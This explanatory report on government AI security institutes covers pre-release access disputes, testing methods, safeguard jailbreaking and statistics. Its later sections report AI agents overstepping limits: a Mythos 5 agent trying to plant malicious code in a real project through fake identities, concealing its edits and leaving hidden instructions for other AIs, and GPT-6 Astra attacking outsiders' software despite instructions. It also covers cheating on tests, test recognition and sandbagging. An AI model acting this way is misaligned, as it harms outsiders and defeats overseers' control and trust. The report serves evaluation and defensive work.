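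Officials finished the framework on time but did not publish it. On 4 August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics, or when companies would start using the framework. Some companies saw a preview, but Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out. A coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published.

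The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* later reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the non-profit.

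The test questions are worth keeping secret because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. It is harder to see why the timetable, the list of participants or the rules for choosing partners should be secret. Unless these are published, a foreign institute can't tell whether it counts as a trusted partner or how long it will have to wait.

### The autumn of 2026

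On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times first reported this, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the newspaper's finding that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access before release.

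Anthropic did not explain why it had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the institute. Its launch announcement, quoted in Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said the company was working with the US government to expand access. Fable 5.1 was generally available and uses the same underlying model, but it blocks some of the sensitive work. British testers could presumably have studied Fable 5.1 as customers after its release, but they would not have seen what the model could do without those blocks.

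The Cabinet Office's first response was mild. It said the institute still worked closely with industry, "including Anthropic", and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Privately, officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) described a fear that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier AI.

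The Next Web suggested that the next launch would show whether this was a single decision or a policy. Anthropic then launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

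A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the models went to partners. The second was "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy with every new frontier model.

The security argument has some force, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American systems too, and each extra organisation with access gives thieves another way to steal the model. But the testers work for a close ally and might well find flaws that the Americans had missed. The official's account of past policy is also hard to reconcile with the record, because the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only three weeks earlier. It had also tested Mythos 5, although the US government had restricted that model to selected American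 organisations.

Neither company gave a public explanation. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The evidence that OpenAI withheld anything is weaker.

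It is unclear whether the White House was also behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, but the request became public more than three weeks after the launch. Anthropic may also have been reacting to the unauthorised actions in the British tests, after which it paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring. The White House's instruction is the likelier explanation, given the company's remark about working with the US government on access, but no one has confirmed it.

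On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the British government early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, citing the Telegraph, attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and reported that access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

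The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the first report of the request and the report of its reversal. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, since Mythos 5.1 had come out 40 days before the reversal. The lost time could not be recovered, because later permission could not give testers pre-release access to a model already on the market. The reversal also only allowed the companies to share their models and did not require them to.

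Commentators drew different lessons. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, had called the Mythos decision "just the start of what is to come". McBride thinks that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that it is "unserious" for a British AI strategy to rely on the country's AI safety institute for more than two more years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, saw a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than the American one. If Brundage is right, the better-equipped institute had to wait because the American review came first.

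### Who gets the days: an illustrative example

Even when testers take orderly turns, the later ones can be left with no time. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the faulty filter, finishes a new model 30 days before its planned release. US agencies review it first, the British institute then takes up to ten days, and the Australian institute goes third. Australia has its own agreement with Anthropic, but in this example it has to wait its turn. The two right-hand columns assume that Larkfield keeps the last seven days to fix whatever problems the testers find.

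| US review | Days for UK | Days for Australia | UK, with time for repairs | Australia, with time for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 days | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 days | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| All three start on day 1 | 30 | 30 | 23 | 23 |

The order's wording could produce a result close to the first row. If the US government uses its full 30 days and foreign institutes count as trusted partners, their testing starts when those 30 days end. They would have time to test only if Larkfield left a gap between giving partners the model and releasing it publicly. A 14-day gap would give the British their ten days and the Australians four, leaving no time for repairs.

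Testing at the same time works much better for everyone except perhaps the developer, whose engineers would have to support three teams at once. The institutes could reduce that work by dividing the tests and sharing the results, for instance with the Americans testing weapons knowledge and the British attacking the filters. That was roughly the hope behind the April 2024 memorandum, but it requires governments to be willing to share.

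### Goodwill or a legal right

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, reacted to the Mythos decision by arguing that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The events of the autumn support part of this argument. A voluntary arrangement can break down even when the developer and the tester are on good terms, because a third party can pressure the developer.

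On the other hand, companies cooperating voluntarily have given help that would be hard to specify in a statute. A law can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it can't easily make an engineer explain odd test results or mention a weakness that nobody has asked about. A company forced to cooperate may send the minimum and have its lawyers answer the questions. Help like the early classifier data that Anthropic shared would probably be the first to stop.

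A British law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. The most obvious law would require testing before a company sells a model in the UK, but Anthropic was not offering this one to British customers. In October, British ministers proposed a power to inspect foreign AI companies, and a broader law of that kind could formally cover the model. Anthropic would then have faced a British legal duty that conflicted with a White House request. It would probably have sided with the US government, which can do it more damage and had already used export controls in June to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models.

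The same imbalance helps explain why the American agreements look more durable than the British ones. Both are voluntary, but the US government can restrict a company's exports and approve or reject its list of partners. The British institute mainly offers good testing. That is very useful to a developer that wants to find flaws in its models before attackers do, but it won't outweigh pressure from the developer's home government.

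The most useful legal right would probably be narrow. The law could require a developer to tell the institute about a coming release, provide the ordinary and reduced versions of the model a fixed number of days beforehand, and confirm that the version it releases is the one tested. Voluntary agreements could cover the rest. Such a right would be most useful to a large market whose customers the developer wants to keep. If a small country passed the same law, developers might release their models there later.

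### Signs that access is failing

Access can shrink long before anyone announces that it has ended. An institute that records only whether it tested a model will miss this, so for each launch it should also record when the model arrived, in which version and with what restrictions. The warning signs include:

- The institute first sees a model on release day or later. One case may be an exception, but in September 2026 Anthropic was reported to have done it twice in a month.
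- Notice gets shorter. Four weeks becomes two, then five days, while the number of evaluations stays the same or even rises.
- The developer sends only the commercial version, so testers can no longer separate ability from safeguards.
- The company changes the model after the test and won't say how much.
- Engineers take a week to answer questions that they used to answer the same day.
- Another government's permission becomes necessary, whether or not any agreement mentions it.
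- A model goes to selected customers for months before its "release", and the developer counts the testing window back from the later date.
- The institute's reports become rarer or blander, or its findings appear only in the developer's own publications.

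## Testing a model and its safeguards

An institute that can test a model with and without its safeguards can measure separately what harm the model could help someone do and how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. The problem is urgent when the model has a dangerous ability and the safeguard against its use is weak.

Newer tests examine how a model behaves. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability tests, which show what a model can do, from alignment tests, which have to establish whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance. The institute accidentally learned a good deal about whether models will misbehave in July 2026, when agents in a routine capability test targeted real people.

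### From a path to harm to a published result

Testers first work out how the model could lead to the harm. Suppose an institute fears that a new model from the invented company Larkfield could help a petty criminal break into a hospital's network. The criminal would have to find a way in, steal a password, reach the machine that holds the patient records and copy them. The testers identify which steps the criminal can't manage alone, and test whether the model can help with those. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) calls this risk modelling and argues that nobody can translate a test result into a judgement of risk without it. If the imagined attacker is a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and testers can take them from recorded conversations with such users.

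The tasks come next, and their cost varies a lot. Question sets are cheap. UK AISI has two private sets, one on chemistry and one on biology, each with over 280 open-ended questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives human specialists' scores as only 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In agent tasks, the model works alone over many steps with software tools. Testers usually hide a short piece of text, the "flag", in a target computer, and the model shows it has broken in by returning the flag.

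*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticises public puzzles of this type as too simple and says they poorly represent the defenders who would monitor a real network. The institute now builds its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and defensive tools.

A score of 60% means little without a comparison, so testers give the same tasks to people or older models. They have to decide how expert the people should be, how long they get and whether they can use the internet. For the hospital test, the right comparison is probably a novice with a search engine, because the criminal already has a search engine.

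UK AISI writes all this down and drafts the report before a model arrives, leaving open only details such as the final prompts. This saves days when a release is imminent and makes it harder for testers to choose whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

Testers then try to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, give the model tools, and train it further if the developer allows. In one experiment, staff at UK AISI spent two weeks improving a model's tools and instructions, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The model also needed only about 13% as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) to reach 25% success. To avoid inflating scores, the institute tunes on one set of tasks and tests on another. It still thinks it generally underestimates what models can do, partly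 because developers often don't let it train them.

A model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, so the institute normally runs each task ten times. A program can check whether the model found a flag. Another language model marks open-ended answers using a rubric written by experts, and testers compare its marks with those of human experts. Laboratory protocols get a mark out of ten, and a mark under five means an essential component is missing. The institute also checked selected protocols in a laboratory, which tests the rubric much better than more marking would.

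Someone also has to read the transcripts, the records of everything the model wrote and did. A run can score zero because the model lacked the skill, because it refused or because the testers' software crashed. Long runs produce far more text than staff can read, so UK AISI has released two free tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help testers find the passages that need close reading.

How thoroughly a model can be tested depends on the time available. In 2024 the institute sorted its tests into three levels. The first level is automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If these turn up something surprising, testers spend one to two weeks examining the model by hand. The deepest tests take several weeks. Specialists probe the model, and sometimes run trials to measure how much it helps real people. The ten days the British got in the Larkfield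 timetable would cover the first level and little more.

The public usually sees less of the test results than the developer does. In its Trends Report, the institute withheld details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and it named no models or companies. That is reasonable for describing a trend, but a hospital can't use the report to choose between two products.

### What ten failures prove

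Suppose Larkfield's model fails the hospital task in all ten runs. This doesn't show that the model can't do the task. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. A model that succeeds one time in five would therefore fail all ten runs about 11% of the time.

To find the highest success rate that the result leaves open, testers conventionally look for the value of *p* at which ten failures would happen only 5% of the time:

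(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, so the testers can be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 26%, but they can't conclude that it is zero. More runs lower the bound, though slowly.

| Runs, all failures | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

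An attacker can also try more often than the testers did. If an attack works 5% of the time, an institute that runs it ten times has about a 60% chance of recording no successes. A criminal who runs it 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation covers only the conditions of the test, because the true rate changes with the tools, the prompts and the time limit. Success is easier to interpret, because it shows that the model can do the task. *Early lessons* was cautious about how much testers can elicit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that a completed task sets a lower bound on ability, but that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another.

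When a score is averaged over many tasks, most of the error comes instead from some tasks being harder than others. UK AISI calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4/√25, or eight percentage points. Running each task 1,000 times instead of ten would hardly reduce it. The institute would need more tasks, and good tasks take a long time to write.

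### How long the safeguards hold

In a safeguard test, the testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's rules forbid. They count the hours of expert work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, UK AISI had found one for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

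The time it takes to bypass a model's safeguards is more informative than a pass or a fail. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, by trying to get each to help with biological misuse. Experts bypassed the first system's safeguards in ten minutes. The second took them over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and would have taken a novice far longer. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, however, and some other recent models could be bypassed with basic attacks that anyone can find.

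The number of hours also applies only to the subject tested. Companies guard against misuse in biology better than in most areas, and the institute found the same model's safeguards much easier to break on other topics. Larkfield could truthfully advertise a seven-hour safeguard even if it covered only one kind of request.

Safeguards do not automatically improve as models do. In data from a public attack competition, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters more.

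Counting expert hours also has weaknesses. A model that breaks the rules may still give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use, so a short time to break the safeguards doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does the attacking, the time an expert would have needed is a weaker measure of the system's safety.

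Open-weight models need a different test, since anyone who downloads one can disable its filters. In October 2026 the institute examined biological models whose developers had filtered the training data to keep the models from learning certain things. The filtering worked and did little damage to legitimate uses, but someone might be able to restore the missing knowledge through further training.

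### What the tests have found since 2024

The British and American institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and another of OpenAI's o1 in December. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so the tests matter mainly as a precedent. They showed that two governments could examine a model together before its release.

By December 2025 the UK institute had done enough testing to describe trends.

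| Task | Best models, 2023 | Best models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | under 9% | 50% |
| Software tasks that take an expert over an hour | under 5% | over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | under 5% | over 60% |

The biology results were easier to connect to a risk because they included a comparison between non-experts using frontier models and non-experts with only the internet. The institute asked both groups to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for the group using models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

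Models still struggled with long cyberattacks. One of the institute's cyber ranges had nine flags, and while models increasingly found the easiest of the first three, they seldom found the other two. This finding was out of date within months. In spring 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better at multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish. The Trends Report had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, the institute estimated that it was doubling every few months, and the pace was increasing.

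In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. The subject suited both sides, since the US centre's brief includes comparing foreign models with American ones. In a separate test, the British institute found that two other models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This gap is roughly how long governments have to prepare before anyone can download a model with a given ability and remove its safeguards.

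The institute's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and it was supposed to last. Experts spent five months building it with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). They did not deliberately include a way in, so the model had to find one, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

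EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained access on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Applying the formula for ten failures to 12 successes in 12 attempts gives a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, with 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

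Those conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The statistics can't correct for that head start. The NCSC still took the result seriously and advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

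*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". After five months of work, the institute has a test on which one generation of models scores 0% and the next scores 100%. Later models can't score any higher, so someone will have to build a harder test to measure further improvement.

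### Budgets, cheating and models that recognise a test

The British institute's 2026 research gives three reasons to be careful with results like these. One is the cost of testing. Agents solve more tasks if testers let them work for longer. When UK AISI raised its limits on computing, it measured higher ability, saw agents solve harder tasks, and got a different estimate of how fast the frontier was moving. It warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheap ones could distort decisions about whether to release a model, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

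Testers should therefore report the budget with each result, since "the model solved 30% of the tasks at $20 a run" is much more useful than the percentage alone. With 50 tasks and ten runs of each, a test costs $10,000 at $20 a run and $250,000 at $500 a run. The larger sum is more than 2% of the American centre's annual funding, and it covers only one model and one risk. Testers can save some of this by stopping early on tasks where the estimate is already precise, and the British institute has released a tool for this, optstop. A sensible spending limit is probably what the attacker in the risk model could afford, with some allowance for falling prices.

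Cheating can make a model's score overstate its skill. A model cheats if it gets the flag by a route the testers didn't intend, for example by finding the answer in a file they left behind. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face the same month were an extreme case. They did so "just to cheat on a cybersecurity test", according to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS.

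Testers can't discard runs in which the model succeeded by an unintended route, because a real attacker wouldn't care about the difference. They have to read each suspicious success and report it separately, which takes skilled staff rather than computing time. A headline success rate from an institute that hasn't done this deserves some suspicion.

The third problem, models that recognise a test, is the hardest to measure. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, and its transcript may not show that suspicion. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview with tools that interpret a model's internal activity. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that they found the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down.

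Hiding the signs of a test is difficult too. In April 2026 UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox that limited its access to other systems. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute searched over 2,700 transcripts for the Trends Report and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. The institute's detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, partly because deliberate failure looks much like an honest mistake.

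For now, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested probably undermines alignment tests more than capability tests. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has the capability whether or not it detected the test, but good behavior under observation is much weaker evidence of how it will behave when unobserved. To learn more, testers need more convincing environments and access to the model's internal activity, which the developer has to provide unless the weights are open.

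### Ten runs in July 2026

On 25 July 2026, agents in one of UK AISI's cyber tests began acting against real people and organisations. The institute was using seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. Most of the 19 unauthorised actions it recorded were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people and left hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real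 Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no real-world harm.

Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The figures imply that nine of the ten affected runs used Mythos 5, which is 21% of the 43 runs with that model. This rate isn't reliable, because the runs were no longer independent once one agent could continue another's work.

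The institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of Tuesday 28 July, when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had started three days earlier, on Saturday 25 July.

The testers were responsible for several of the causes. They gave the agents internet access, switched off the cyber filters and didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But the agent behaved similarly in other runs where it had everything it needed. The institute acknowledges that it accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision soon enough.

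It is less clear what the agent believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was "genuinely real", but the agent apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that reasons its way to the conclusion that nobody is real is dangerous whether or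 not it believes that conclusion.

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct severe in its own assessment. The company and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether newer models did better because of training or because they are better at recognising a test. If the models are recognising the test, the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory.

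OpenAI's models don't show the same improvement. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so the model being tested couldn't reach any real system. GPT-6 Astra attempted complete attacks on outsiders' software more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It did so less often when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, but it didn't stop. The researchers think the model's awareness of the simulation may explain some of this, but they are still concerned.

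### What a new institute needs first

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later. By then, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring of test runs, and changed how it designs tests. Several of its teams did the work, with support from the NCSC. A two-month pause would be very hard on a smaller institute, and many of the precautions are easier to build in from the start.

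Internet access should be off by default. The British agents had access so that they could download tools, but a new institute can often copy the tools into the sandbox beforehand. If a test needs a live connection, a named person should justify it and list the sites the agent may reach. Someone should also check that the connection is off when it is meant to be. Anthropic found four incidents in tests from a single outside partner, which had told Claude that it had no internet access when a configuration mistake had connected it.

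The monitoring system has to be able to stop a run as well as record it. If a small team can't monitor its agents over a weekend, it shouldn't run them then. Staff should also confirm that each task has a legitimate solution, state the task's limits in the prompt, and prevent runs from leaving messages or accounts for one another. These safeguards should not depend on the model obeying its instructions, because GPT-6 Astra disobeyed when testers told it not to use the internet.

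A new institute also needs to know whom to contact after an incident. The British institute had to deal with GitHub, both developers, the people the agents had contacted, and the evaluation group METR, which acted as an outside reviewer. It published its account within about a week. The publicity was embarrassing, but an institute that expects companies to report their incidents should also report its own. Australia's institute has some local help from *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance now available on the government's cyber security site.

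Even a well-run test before release may come too late for some dangers. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, when a company's own staff are already using the model. An institute with a dozen engineers can't watch for these risks in every company. It would do better to start with question sets, safeguard tests and sealed test ranges, and leave tests of agents with live internet access to a partner that can monitor them around the clock.

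## Getting developers to fix what a test finds

A test makes a model safer only if the developer acts on the result. The best evidence that developers do act comes from September 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each described weaknesses that the British and American institutes had found in their safeguards. Each company also described what it had changed in response. Both accounts are specific enough to make the fixes credible. They are less useful for judging whether the companies would have found the same weaknesses themselves, and neither mentions a delayed release.

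### From a private report to a release

Institutes first report a weakness to the developer privately, because publishing a working jailbreak would let attackers use it before anyone had blocked it. Software security has worked this way for decades. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September 2025 study with the NCSC on how far these methods can apply to AI safeguards. The fit is imperfect because a filter trained to catch one jailbreak may still miss a slightly different one, while a programmer can often fix a software flaw for good.

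UK AISI's work on OpenAI's defences against biological misuse shows the whole process from test to fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the testers began attacking prototypes of the safeguards in May 2025. The company strengthened the prototypes and returned them to be attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, in July and GPT-5 in August.

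| Step | Who decides | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a weakness | The institute | UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports |
| Judging how serious it is | The developer | OpenAI triaged the reports, and its own policy defined misuse |
| Choosing a fix | The developer | OpenAI changed product settings, enforcement and the training of its classifiers |
| Testing again | Both, because the institute needs the new version | OpenAI built special configurations for later rounds |
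| Releasing the model | The developer's leadership | OpenAI launched two products while the work went on |
| Telling the public | Mostly the developer | OpenAI published its account in September |

Developers gain influence over what gets fixed by judging how serious a weakness is. If a government biologist thought an answer was dangerous but OpenAI's policy allowed it, the safeguards had worked as designed and there was nothing to fix. The institute would then have to argue about the policy itself, which a retest can't settle.

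OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on the model's risks published at launch, describes how the release decision works. OpenAI prepared an internal report on the safeguards. The company's Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Outside testers can supply evidence but have no vote in the decision.

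### The fixes on record

OpenAI made the quickest documented fix, closing two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them. A team at US CAISI had found the flaws in July 2025 and at first thought attackers couldn't use them because of other protections. The team then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself and got past those protections about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

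The fix probably came after customers had started using ChatGPT Agent, because US CAISI attacked the released version. Its early access had mainly helped the team understand how the system was built.

The British reports led to more varied repairs. Testers found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring system, some by hand and some with automated tools. OpenAI used the jailbreaks to improve the monitor and measure the improvement. The testers also found product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering a check, and OpenAI corrected those settings.

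Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of the company's classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept finding weaknesses afterwards. Many of these were ways to disguise a harmful request so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic patched some and improved its detection of others.

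One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because it decided that blocking the single attack wasn't enough and that it needed to deal with the whole class of weakness behind it. This is probably the strongest documented case of an institute shaping a technical guardrail, because the company changed the design of its defences. The testers had also recently built an automated system that produced an effective universal jailbreak, and Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards when it wrote its account.

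In both accounts, developers repaired filters, monitors and other parts of the product around the main model. A developer can change these without retraining the model, which helps explain how a fix can take one day. If the model itself tends to ignore limits or deceive people, fixing it is likely to take much longer.

The British government's figures are less informative. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 as evidence that the institute identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" in pre-release evaluations, but a reader can't tell from this how many the companies fixed. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) goes further, saying that the institute's work strengthens safeguards in real systems and helps companies make decisions about deployment, but it doesn't name any of those systems or decisions.

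### How much longer the safeguards hold

In UK AISI's best-known figures on safeguards, the expert work needed to jailbreak a system rose from ten minutes to over seven hours, which looks like the result one would hope for from this repair work. UK AISI says the first of the two systems was jailbroken through a vulnerability that was already public, while the second required the experts to develop a new universal jailbreak. The institute attributes the increase to extra layers of defence at several companies, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to greater efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

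But the comparison can't show that the institute's testing caused the improvement. The two unnamed systems may come from different companies, and the forty-fold difference could be partly because one company spent heavily on safeguards and the other didn't. To measure the effect of repairs, testers would have to attack the same system before and after the repairs were made.

The work on OpenAI's biology safeguards comes closer to that comparison. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full moderation system "substantially strengthened" over the summer. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker who set off as many flags would probably have been banned before finishing. This is encouraging, though OpenAI gave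 no success rates from before and after the work.

Fixes also become less effective as attackers find new methods. UK AISI announced its automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems only five months after the two companies described their improvements. An institute has to keep attacking a fix to know whether it still works.

### GPT-6 Astra: a finding without a clear fix

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, UK AISI ran simulations that produced a less welcome kind of finding, about the model's own behaviour. The institute made internet access appear to be on by accident, and Astra attacked outsiders' software in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI published both rates in the system card.

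A clear instruction seems to remove most of the problem, but the model's recorded reasoning is less reassuring. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to bring out the behaviour, Astra always considered the limits of its task but often exceeded them. It frequently asked the user for permission, then sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases despite recognising that they were automated.

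Astra was aware of the simulation, which weakens the evidence somewhat. The model sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in its surroundings, and it may attack only when it knows that nothing is real. A separate test went better for OpenAI. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

The UK AI Security Institute found Astra more prone to unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this finding on launch day, 25 days before the institute's own post about it. But the company launched the model anyway, and left the finding out of the seven points it called most important to know about the launch's safety. One of those points was that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol".

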